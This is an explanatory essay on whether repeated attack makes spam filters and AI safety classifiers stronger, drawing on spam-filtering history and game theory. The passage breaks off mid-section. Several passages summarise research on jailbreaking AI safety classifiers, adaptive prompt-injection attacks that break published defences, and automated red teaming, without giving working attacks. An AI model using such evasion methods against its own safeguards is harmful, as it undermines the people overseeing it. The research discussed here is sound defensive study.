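# Does continuous attack make classifiers and filters stronger?

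## What does it mean to strengthen a filter by attacking it?

Spam filters separate unwanted email from wanted email, misinformation detectors try to identify false stories and posts, and safety classifiers block harmful content going into or coming out of an AI model. All of them face people who try to get past them and who change methods when one stops working. A common view holds that these attacks make a filter stronger, because developers can train it on each attack that someone finds. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "stronger" means.

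### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers first compute a number and use it to choose the category. Logistic regression, a simple type, checks a message for certain features (a word, a link, a known sender), adds up a weight for each feature present, and converts the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). If the sum starts at −2, the word "invoice" adds 0.5, and a link to a week-old website adds 2.5, then the sum is 1 and the score is about 0.73, or a 73 percent probability of spam. During training, the program adjusts the weights until its scores for many messages with known labels are as close to those labels as possible.

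A filter is a classifier plus a rule that blocks, diverts or passes what the classifier has scored. The rule needs a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails scored 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a legitimate input that the filter blocks, and a false negative is an unwanted input that it lets through. Take 10,000 messages, of which 4,000 are spam, and run one classifier at two thresholds (the results are invented for illustration):

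| Threshold | Spam blocked | Spam let through (false negatives) | Legitimate mail blocked (false positives) | Legitimate mail passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,900 | 100 | 60 | 5,940 |
| 0.95 | 3,600 | 400 | 3 | 5,997 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 lets through 57 more legitimate messages and 300 more pieces of spam, with no change to the classifier. Anyone can therefore make a filter stop more attacks by lowering the threshold, but the filter will also block more legitimate mail. A claim that a filter has grown stronger means little unless the false-positive rate stays fixed or is reported with the claim.

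The share of spam matters too. Google considers a case where only 0.01 percent of emails are spam, or one message in 10,000. At a threshold of 0.5, this filter blocks 1 percent of legitimate mail, so it would block about 100 legitimate messages and might still miss the one spam message. Safety classifiers that look for rare and dangerous requests are probably closer to this case than to ordinary spam filtering.

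### The retraining loop

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after deployment, the attacker changes an unwanted input so that the trained filter passes it. A spammer who replaces the link in the example above with a picture lowers the sum by 2.5 and the score from 0.73 to 0.18. In a poisoning attack, the attacker feeds the filter misleading data during training so that it learns to misclassify inputs. A filter that keeps learning from its traffic is open to both attacks, because the messages it receives this week become its training data next week.

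Developers respond to evasion with a retraining loop, which starts with detecting what got through. This is hard because a successful evasion looks like ordinary mail to the filter. Users can report some of it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for screening what people ask of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools), uses a stronger AI model as a judge. The judge receives the interaction and a description of what the agent may do, but not the guardrail's verdict, and predicts whether the interaction was permissible. An independent review then settles the cases where judge and guardrail disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. The sample is useful because two models can be wrong about the same message. This framework mostly revises a written list of intents instead of retraining its classifier, but any loop has the same problem of finding the correct labels.

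The developer adds the labelled misses to the training data and retrains. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, a 2026 account of a guardrail in live use, the developers train a new model from the same base each round, using all the examples kept so far. To stop the training set from growing too fast, they keep only 50 to 70 percent of each batch of 4,000.

The next step is to check, before release, that the filter still catches old attacks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into reproducible test cases that can be rerun on later versions. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), which deals with sorting documents, keeps a frozen set of examples out of training and automatically fails any new model that does worse on it than the old one. The paper treats improvement on this set as real improvement. That is fair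 for the kinds of document in the set, but the set contains none of the tricks that attackers invent after it is frozen.

False positives need a limit of their own. The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* passes or fails on its F1 score, which combines false positives and false negatives in one number. F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by that same figure plus the false positives and false negatives. In the spam example, F1 is 0.98 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.95 at a threshold of 0.95, so choosing by F1 alone would favor the setting that blocks twenty times as much legitimate mail. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes a cleaner rule, though it gives no results. A new model ships only if recall (the share of attacks that the filter catches) holds up and false positives stay within a set limit. Attackers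 then start probing the new version, and the loop begins again.

Some of what a filter gains from retraining has nothing to do with attackers. Ordinary mail also changes as new companies, slang and kinds of receipt appear, which engineers call concept drift. A retrained filter would therefore do somewhat better than its year-old predecessor even if spammers had been inactive all year.

### Real attackers and paid ones

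The attacks used to strengthen a filter can come from criminals or from the developer's own side. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) call these the "reactive" and "proactive" arms races in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014. In the reactive version, the attacker studies the filter and finds a way round it, and the designer then collects the new samples and retrains, or adds features that detect the trick. In the proactive version, the designer simulates likely attacks and prepares for them before release. They argue that this slows real attackers, because each step then takes more effort, skill and money. This is a reasoned expectation, and confirming it would require measuring attackers' effort.

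The advantage of learning from real attackers is that their attacks are by definition the ones that matter. But according to SecWest's abstract, real attacks come rarely and unpredictably after launch, so they don't provide a steady supply of new failures to learn from. Attackers who succeed also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Red teaming is the authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and automated red teaming makes it possible to run many attacks. In *CART* (2026), one AI model writes attacks, another receives them and a third judges the outcome, and each result helps to choose the next attempt. For every target that had a baseline for comparison, this method found more failures than replaying a fixed list of attacks. *CART* also warns that its results do not estimate failure rates in real deployment. The same limit applies to testers in general, because finding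 a weakness does not show how often criminals would find it.

Human testers find problems that automated tests miss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a set of safety classifiers, reports that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and it recommends periodic human attack alongside them. Development and human testing also showed that ordinary infrastructure bugs could produce jailbreaks (ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards). Retraining a classifier can't fix bugs in the software around it, so some of the strength gained from attack comes from fixing that software rather than from the classifier's learning.

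### Three claims about strength

"The attacks made the filter stronger" can mean that the filter now stops the attacks already tried against it, that it also stops new ones, or that breaking it now takes the attacker more effort. People often treat these as the same claim, but each needs its own evidence.

A filter can become stronger against attacks it has already seen. This is easy to test by replaying the old attacks against the new version, at a false-positive rate no higher than before. A retraining loop with a decent check should pass almost by construction. This is a modest kind of strength, but the check is still useful because without it a filter can keep losing and relearning the same defences. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019), a study of simulated robots that evolve against each other as predators and prey,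 explains how. One side uses strategy A, which beats B. The other side moves from B to C, which beats A. The first side answers with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the other side returns to B, the first side returns to A, and the sequence repeats. Each move is an improvement against the current opponent, but the improvements don't accumulate. In the same way, a spammer can profit from returning to an old trick that the filter no longer catches after its latest training.

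Measuring a filter's strength against **attacks it has not seen** requires held-out attacks, which are used only for testing. The usual random split is too lenient, because one spam campaign may consist of thousands of variants of a single message. Some variants end up in the training set and others in the test set, so the test mostly measures memorization. *Persona Guardrail* keeps all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split. An even stricter test holds out a whole attack family, a group of attacks that rely on the same trick however they are worded.

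Even that leaves out the attacker's reaction. Ordinary testing assumes that future inputs will resemble the existing data, but Biggio and colleagues point out that an intelligent adversary breaks this assumption. Researchers therefore distinguish a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence, from an adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts against that particular defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used both to test defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads are meant to divert it from its user's task. Defences with low attack success rates on static tests had rates of up to 50.0 percent under adaptive attack. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so 50 percent is not the rate to expect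 across all tasks, but the static results were not enough to rank the defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 well-known defences with adaptive attacks, some fully and the rest substantially.

Two experiments from outside filtering give different answers on whether training on old attacks helps with new ones. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Programs that evolved against a single opponent beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs between them, but any one of them beat only about 28 percent. When each new program instead had to face all the earlier winners, later programs became more general, as measured against human-written programs that played no part in training.

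Simione and Nolfi, however, describe a 1998 experiment in which robots trained against an archive of all past champions. The robots kept improving against the archive but ended up less effective than robots trained without one. Simione and Nolfi attribute this to overfitting, since an archive can hold many opponents that differ little from one another. Their own remedy works much like the check in a retraining loop. Robots evolve against 10 opponents, are then tested against all 80, and are discarded if they improved against the 10 by getting worse against the rest. Keeping every old attack in the training data therefore appears to protect a filter well against those attacks, but its effect on new ones seems to depend on how varied the old ones were.

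A filter can fail against every determined attacker and still have become much harder to break. Evidence of this has to measure the hours, money, skill or number of attempts that comparable attackers need to reach the same goal. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares two AI models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the more protected one. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI also found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

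That is good evidence that a filter can become much harder to break while remaining breakable. It is weaker evidence that attacks caused the change, because successive models differ in many ways besides the attacks their developers learned from. The extra effort may also fall only on the first person to break the filter, since others can copy a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

### The Red Queen effect

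Suppose an email provider retrains its filter steadily for a year and lets through 2.5 percent of spam in both January and December. The retraining may still have helped, because the December spam may be much harder to catch and the filter may have improved just enough to keep up. This is the Red Queen effect, in which both sides change but their relative performance stays the same. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed it in 1973 to describe species that must keep adapting just to hold their position against one another.

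(Usage varies. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* reserves "Red Queen" for the circular kind of change and calls steady escalation an "arms race". Here the term covers any unchanged score that hides change on both sides.)

Biologists can investigate directly what produces the flat line by running a time-shift experiment, which pits one side against opponents from another date. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, froze leaves from eight trees at four points between June and September. They then tested 768 samples of September bacteria against viruses from all four dates. The bacteria resisted viruses from every earlier date better than September viruses, whether or not the viruses came from the same tree, so their resistance had grown and was fairly general.

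An email provider that stores its old filters and its old spam can do the same. With invented figures, and with the false-positive rate held equal throughout, the share of spam let through might look like this:

| | January's spam | December's spam |
|---|---|---|
| January's filter | 2.5% | 20% |
| December's filter | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The provider's yearly statistics would contain only the two figures of 2.5 percent, but the other two show what changed. January's filter would miss a fifth of December's spam, so the spammers have changed their methods. December's filter misses very little of January's spam, so the retraining worked. If neither side had changed, all four figures would be about 2.5 percent. If both sides had kept returning to earlier methods, December's filter might do worse on January's spam than January's filter did.

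The 0.5 percent supports only the claim about attacks the filter has seen, since January's spam has probably been in its training data for months. The 20 percent measures how well January's filter handles later attacks, but December's spammers designed their messages to beat December's filter and might do even better against January's if they targeted it. None of the four cells measures the spammers' effort, so the table can't show whether reaching the same 2.5 percent took ten times as much work in December as in January.

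## Did email spam filters grow stronger under attack?

Email filters have been under attack for longer than almost any other kind of filter. Spam grew from about 10 percent of all email in 1998 to as much as 80 percent in 2007, but by then only a small fraction of it reached anyone's inbox. Filters had clearly improved, but email providers were building other defences in the same years, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning from spammers' attacks.

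### Counting words

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) popularised a filter that counts words. Graham, a programmer, had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. One rule, which looked only for the word "click", caught 79.7 percent of his spam, with 1.2 percent false positives. But the last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

The word-counting method, known as naive Bayes, learns from a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail. For each word, the program divides the share of spam messages that contain it by the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The result is the word's likelihood ratio. A word that appears in 10 percent of spam and 0.5 percent of legitimate mail has a ratio of 20, and a word five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam has a ratio of 1/5. To judge a new message, the program takes the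 general odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio of each word it finds:

odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, even though words like "credit" and "card" tend to appear together.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the filter blocks anything with a spam probability above 0.9, or odds above 9 to 1. A message with three suspicious words, with ratios of 20, 10 and 5, has odds of 1,000 to 1 and goes to the spam folder. The spammer then adds five ordinary words with a ratio of 1/5 each. Together they divide the odds by 3,125, leaving 0.32 to 1, or a probability of about 24 percent, so the message gets through with all three suspicious words still in it.

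Users report the message, and the provider retrains the filter. The five ordinary words now appear in more of the known spam, so their ratios move towards 1. The table shows how this affects the spam and a legitimate message, perhaps an invoice, that contains the same five words and two of the suspicious ones (ratios 20 and 5).

| Ratio of each ordinary word | Odds for the spam | Odds for the honest message |
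|---|---|---|
| 1/5 (before retraining) | 0.32, passes | 0.03, passes |
| 1/2 | 31, blocked | 3.1, passes |
| 1 | 1,000, blocked | 100, blocked |

At a ratio of 1/2, retraining has restored detection and the honest message still arrives. If spammers keep using the five words until the words are as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the filter still catches the spam, but the words are no longer evidence that the honest message is legitimate. Unless the filter learns other signs of honest mail, its improved detection comes with more false positives.

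Graham's own version trained on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and judged new mail by the 15 words whose spam probabilities were furthest from neutral. It counted each appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice to reduce false positives. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives, though he both trained and tested it on his own mail.

He expected the method to benefit from attack. When spammers replaced a letter in a rude word with a zero to get past simple filters, the misspelling became better evidence of spam than the correct spelling, since honest people hardly ever write it. He also thought ordinary words would be hard to exploit, because the useful ones differ from person to person. One spam message that got past his filter happened to contain the names of three programming languages and the surname of a friend, a combination a stranger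 would have trouble guessing. A provider that trains one filter for millions of people loses much of this protection, because a spammer can open an account there and send test messages until one gets through.

### Two tricks at Hotmail

Microsoft trained an early spam filter on mail that 20 people had collected and labelled, then left it unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" were good signs of spam for a long time. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add. Microsoft responded at Hotmail, its webmail service, by asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and it kept retraining its filter on those labels.

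Microsoft researchers measured how often spam sent to Hotmail used two tricks for disguising a word. Both exploit HTML, the code that tells a mail program how to display a message, and both leave the word looking normal to the reader. The encoding trick replaces a letter with its numeric code. Honest senders rarely encode an ordinary letter, so filters could treat the code itself as a sign of spam, and the trick's share fell from 5 percent of spam in 2003 to 0 percent by 2004. The comment trick splits a word with an invisible note in the code. Spammers can do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and the trick's share rose from 7 percent to 15 percent over the same period.

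Spammers seem to have dropped the encoding trick because filters could detect it, and they made more use of the trick that filters handled worse. The figures are shares of spam sent, so they don't show how much of that 15 percent reached anyone. But they suggest that a filter gains most from an attack that leaves a mark not found in legitimate mail.

The researchers also noticed that some techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their release at Hotmail. Yet in tests for the Text REtrieval Conference, a US government-supported evaluation series, filters performed about equally well on old and new mail. Spam was changing quickly, but nobody could say whether it was getting harder to catch. Spammers might only have been rotating among tricks, much as Simione and Nolfi's simulated robots returned to strategies they had dropped.

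### Old filters against new spam

A time-shift experiment can help separate those two possibilities, and *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) reports something close to one. It tested SpamAssassin, a free filter whose developers write rules to catch particular spamming tricks. Each rule adds points to a message's score, and the filter normally treats a total above 5 as spam. The team ran six versions, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. The team switched off every rule that relied on outside information, because nobody had kept complete copies of the old lists of known spam senders.

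The new rules in each version matched the most spam around the time of release and less afterwards, except in the 2009 version, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted. The January 2007 version was the best of the six for more than 65 percent of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam sent in 2007. Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers drop a tactic when they notice that filters detect it. That is plausible, but developers tend to write a rule when a tactic is already common, so some tactics would have declined afterwards even if spammers had ignored filters.

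Some spammers' tricks nearly disappeared after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Invalid message identifiers in the style of Microsoft Outlook fell from 23 percent of spam to 1 percent, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13 percent to 1 percent. Other signs of spam became more common after detection. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1 percent to 5 percent, and sending computers with names typical of a home internet connection rose from 1 percent to 7 percent. Spammers who send through hijacked home computers probably find it harder to hide those names than to stop using capitals.

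The team also sorted the messages into four groups by which versions caught them. The table below shows the percentage of each group caught, and its bottom row is a rough average weighted by group size.

| Group of spam | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by most versions | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 on | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
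| Caught only in 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Whole archive | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

The rise from 30 percent to 87 percent suggests that SpamAssassin's rules grew stronger over time and that its developers did more than keep up with new spam. But most of the archive is older than the 2009 version, so this is mainly strength against attacks already seen. The archive also contains no legitimate mail, so the experiment could not show whether later versions blocked more of that too.

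The table also shows that some versions caught less of a group than earlier versions had. The 2002 version caught 18 percent of the third group, and the versions of 2004 to 2007 caught almost none of it. The 2009 version missed the whole fourth group, although its predecessor had caught a third of it. SpamAssassin's developers regularly retired old rules (they removed 253 and added 92 for the 2009 version), and they seem to have concentrated on kinds of spam that made up at least 10 percent of the total. The fourth group had fallen below 10 percent in 2001 but was growing slightly again by the end of the archive.

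Spammers also do not all change their methods at the same time. In 2010 the newest filter version was the best match for 60 percent of spam, and the 2007 version was the best match for more than 15 percent. Guerra and colleagues think some spammers use old bulk-mail software or still believe old tricks work. They suggest combining old and new filters, because a filter designed only for the latest attack can let older ones through.

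### How quickly a filter goes stale

SpamAssassin's rules target specific tricks. A filter that learns from thousands of small features might lose accuracy more slowly, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested one in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*. ("Ham" is legitimate mail.) They used two people's mailboxes, one with 160,000 messages from about eight months and the other with about 207,000 from eleven months. They always tested the filter on the most recent month of mail and trained it on a single month, which they moved progressively further into the past. The filter used logistic regression on four-character fragments from the start of each message.

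The study's main measure of error is, in effect, the chance that the filter gives a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random piece of spam. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a filter can't improve its result just by blocking more messages. In the first mailbox, the error was 0.02 percent with fresh training data, 0.2 percent with data about six months old and 0.1 percent with data about seven months old. In the second, it rose from about 0.015 percent to 0.025 percent over roughly ten months, a change well within the margin of uncertainty.

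A filter that nobody retrained for months got worse, by up to ten times in one mailbox and hardly at all in the other, but it remained quite usable. Hotmail's spammers, by contrast, adapted within a week. One likely reason for the difference is that spammers had cause to study Hotmail's filter and test messages against it, while nobody was designing spam for a filter that existed only in an experiment. The study therefore measures how spam and legitimate mail drifted over time, rather than the effect of attacks on the filter.

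Some of the errors had nothing to do with spammers. In one run on the second mailbox, the filter misjudged 60 legitimate messages, 26 of which were newsletters from organisations such as the *New York Times* and CNN. Martins da Cruz and Cormack traced these errors to the month the owner subscribed.

The researchers' most useful result for the retraining loop came from updating only the spam in the training data. A provider can easily collect fresh spam from traps, while fresh legitimate mail is private and harder to label. When the researchers trained the filter on new spam and old legitimate mail from the first mailbox, it caught nearly all the spam but also marked a rapidly growing share of legitimate messages as spam. It had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, using clues such as time zones, server names and message identifiers that contain the time.

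Removing those clues fixed the problem in the first mailbox. In the second, errors still rose for whichever kind of mail the researchers had not updated. A filter regularly retrained on new attacks but not on new legitimate messages may therefore catch more attacks simply because it has become more likely to label any message spam.

### Tricks the filter cannot read

Retraining also depends on the filter extracting something useful from the message. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, argues that filters had often failed to do this. Before a filter can count words, its parser has to divide the message into words or other features. The classifier learns from examples, but the parser follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote. A spammer who finds a gap in those rules can use it against every copy of the software.

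In the Hotmail comment trick, a parser that treats the hidden comment as a break between words splits "free" into "fr" and "ee". Retraining can still help, because the two fragments may soon become good evidence of spam. But the spammer can then split the word elsewhere, or split a different word, and the filter has to learn the new fragments.

Image spam was harder to filter. Spammers began to put the sales pitch in an image and surround it with random, harmless text. Labeling thousands of these messages as spam would only make a word-counting filter treat the harmless words as slightly more suspicious. Software that reads text in images was too slow for mail servers at the time. Email providers blocked images that a message loaded from the web, so spammers embedded them in the message itself. Providers then compared each image with known spam images, so spammers changed every copy slightly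 or cut the image into pieces for the mail program to reassemble. At each step, engineers had to build a new way of examining the message before retraining could help.

Zdziarski traces nearly every recent attack he knew of to a weakness in parsing, and he dismisses random words and passages from books as a waste of spammers' time. That seems to conflict with the worked example, in which five ordinary words beat the filter. Those words probably worked because they were well chosen. Random words have ratios near 1 on average, so they change the odds very little.

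He proposes letting the parser learn too. It would track which characters appear in informative words (those with a spam probability near 0 or 1) and divide the text at the uninformative characters. In his small example, the letter F appears only in informative words, so the parser keeps it, while H appears only in uninformative ones and becomes a divider. The article lists some useful fragments that this method found but gives no error rates, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that his remedy works.

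Google made a related change to Gmail in 2023, fifteen years after Zdziarski's complaint, with RETVec, a new method of turning text into numbers for a classifier. Madhyamam's *Google creates spam detection using AI to make Gmail safer* describes its purpose as catching messages altered with typos, emojis and special characters. GlockApps' *Gmail's Biggest Security Update* quotes Google's developers as saying that it improved the spam detection rate by 38 percent over the previous method and reduced false positives.

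### Who sent it, and what it cost

A filter can also judge a message by its email headers, which record the software that created it and the route it took. In the second mailbox that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied, a filter that read only the headers did almost as well as one that read the whole message, while a filter that read only the body did much worse. The body-only filter also lost accuracy faster as its training data grew older, with its error rising from about 0.02 percent to 0.1 percent. In the first mailbox, removing the headers raised the error nearly tenfold. The researchers suggest, though they did not test it, that spammers constantly rewrite their text but keep sending it through much the same networks of hijacked computers.

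The filter in that experiment learned from headers the same way it learned from text, so it was still learning from attacks. But a spammer can change a word for free, while changing how the mail travels costs money. Graham had guessed in 2002 that innocent-looking headers would be even harder to fake than innocent-looking text.

Providers also keep records of each sender's reputation. The simplest record is a blacklist of internet addresses that have sent spam. By 2007 most lists updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented hijacked home computers, which at least one operator offered for $3 a month each. Blacklists also produce false positives, since an honest sender can inherit an address that a spammer used earlier.

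Authentication makes reputation more reliable by letting a mail server check that a message really comes from the domain it claims (such as a company's web address). It doesn't detect spam, because spammers can register and authenticate their own domains. When Microsoft's SenderID appeared in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. But authentication stops spammers from using a trusted company's name, and a new domain has no good reputation to exploit.

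In 2023, Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported that Gmail users received 75 percent fewer unauthenticated messages after Google began to require some form of authentication. Since February 2024, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. In November 2025, Google began to enforce these rules more strictly, temporarily or permanently rejecting messages that break them.

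Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, from a company that sells authentication services, also cites Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Google says it blocks roughly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so the drop equals about 18 days of blocked messages. The comparison is loose because many of the unauthenticated messages were not spam, and many of their senders may have started to authenticate.

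Users' reports work on senders as well as on words. Leave Me Alone, an inbox-cleaning service that relays Google's guidance, gives the recommended limit for bulk senders. They should keep the share of their mail that people report as spam below 0.1 percent and avoid reaching 0.3 percent. A spammer can reword a message that users have reported, but the complaints still count against the domain that sent it. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* puts Gmail's users at 3 billion, so even a campaign that only a tiny share of recipients report can produce a clear signal within hours. A small company that retrains its own filter has nothing comparable, however carefully it studies each attack. (Reports are also training data, which makes them a possible route for poisoning.)

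Filters also raise the cost of getting each response to spam. Graham estimated that sending a million messages cost at least about $200 and drew at most 15 responses, or about $13 per response. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the messages raises that to about $267. He predicted that good enough filters would make spam unprofitable, and that spammers would then stop sending it.

Spammers kept going because hijacked computers made sending cheap, and because a spammer who steals a bank password can still profit after many more failures than one who sells pills. One of the abrupt falls in spam during those years had little to do with filters. It appears in the second mailbox that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied, in November 2008, when McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on, went offline.

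### Gmail's 99.9 percent

The success rate Google publishes for Gmail's filters has barely changed in years. In ITPro's older, undated report *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, Google claimed more than 99.9 percent accuracy and estimated that 50 to 70 percent of the messages Gmail received were spam. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeated the percentage for phishing and malware. In the summer of 2026, Google's *AI-powered email for everyone* and *Email that keeps your private information safe* still gave 99.9 percent and said Gmail blocked nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, which comes to about 14 billion a day.

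All of these figures come from Google. To calculate the share of spam it blocks, a provider needs to know how much it missed, which it can only estimate from users' reports and samples. The 99.9 percent figure also leaves out false positives. Even if it is right, about 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through. These are likely to be the better-made ones, since crude bulk spam, which poses little danger, is easy to catch and raises the percentage.

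The figure could have stayed at 99.9 percent because filters and spam both improved, as the Red Queen effect predicts, or because spam hardly changed. Google's account of its recent models supports the first explanation. According to a Google statement relayed by OODA Loop, the company first deployed large language models trained on spam and phishing in late 2023, because such models are good at recognizing messages with similar meanings. Wen (2024), a Google product director, writes in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model blocks 20 percent more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. When another part of the system flags a risky message, a second model, introduced just before Black Friday, weighs hundreds of signals and chooses a response.

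The 20 percent and RETVec's 38 percent presumably describe one part of the system on its own, or a difficult subset of messages, because Gmail already blocked 99.9 percent of spam and couldn't stop 20 or 38 percent more of the same spam. If so, the part that reads the text misses a good deal of spam by itself, and other layers account for much of the 99.9 percent.

Wen also reports that users complained of 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This measure is closer to what people experience, and the drop came during a surge in email traffic. But Google had introduced several security features over the year, so the drop can't be credited to the language model alone. Google also expected attackers to adjust and return in a second wave later in the season, as they usually do.

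To find out how much each layer contributes, a provider would have to switch the layers off one at a time and count what gets through. Gmail came close to this by accident on 24 January 2026, when a temporary fault triggered so many automatic retries that they overloaded its spam-checking systems. Google (2026) reported high failure rates in spam checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes, during which affected messages carried a warning that Gmail had not scanned them. The incident report covers the warnings, delivery delays and missing labels, but not how much more spam reached inboxes.

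## What can theory promise a filter that trains against its attacker?

An email provider can't hold its attackers constant while it measures its filter, but theorists can do so on paper. They specify what the attacker can do, what resources each trick takes and what information the filter gets, then work out the best result either side can reach. Some of their results are surprisingly favourable to a filter that learns from attacks, while others rule out a perfect filter. These results differ mostly because they start from different assumptions.

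### A game between a spammer and a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tre
ats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains a little from each correct decision and loses from each error. In the experiments, the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting spam through. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses some for every change made to it. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words and loses 1 unit for each, so the spammer will add up to 20 words to get a message through and will leave it unchanged if it would need more.

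The spammer's best response is the least-effort set of changes that brings the message under the threshold. In the earlier naive Bayes example, a spam message has odds of 1,000 to 1, the filter blocks anything above 9 to 1, and each well-chosen ordinary word divides the odds by 5. Three added words bring the odds down to 8 to 1. A fourth would take more effort and gain nothing, so the spammer stops at three.

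This thrift gives the filter something to look for. The disguised message sits just under the threshold, and removing any one of the added words would send it back over, to 40 to 1. Dalvi and colleagues' filter therefore works backwards from the message it receives, x′, to the originals that a thrifty spammer would have turned into it:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x whose best disguise is x′

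(The sum also includes x′ itself if the spammer had no reason to change it.) The filter then compares this probability with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote x′. The researchers tested it on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results with the smallest penalty for false positives:

| Filter and attack | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
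|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words replaced by synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The adversary-aware filter recovered everything the ordinary filter had lost when spammers added words, and most of what it had lost when they substituted synonyms. But the game assumes that each player knows the other's costs, that the filter has clean training data, and that the spammer believes the filter doesn't account for disguised spam. Real spammers and providers have to guess most of this.

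False positives fall because the filter is built on the assumption that a spammer who can easily disguise a message will always do so. It therefore classifies an undisguised message as legitimate, which lets through some legitimate messages that merely look like spam. The same rule would also let through spam from a spammer who stopped disguising messages.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with both sides updating from the latest round of messages. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round. But when spammers could add words, the two sides never settled, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. Spammers added the most innocent-looking words, which then became common in spam and stopped looking innocent. In the next round spammers dropped those words, so the words looked innocent again and spammers went back to adding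 them.

### Three disguises

A smaller game shows what goes wrong. Suppose a spammer has three disguises, A, B and C. The filter can block any two at a time, but blocking all three would stop too much legitimate mail.

A spammer can alternate between two attacks, A and B, against a filter that trains only on the last attack. Once the filter has seen A, it blocks A, so the spammer sends B. The filter then switches to blocking B, and the spammer goes back to A. Every attempt gets through, although the filter had the capacity to block both.

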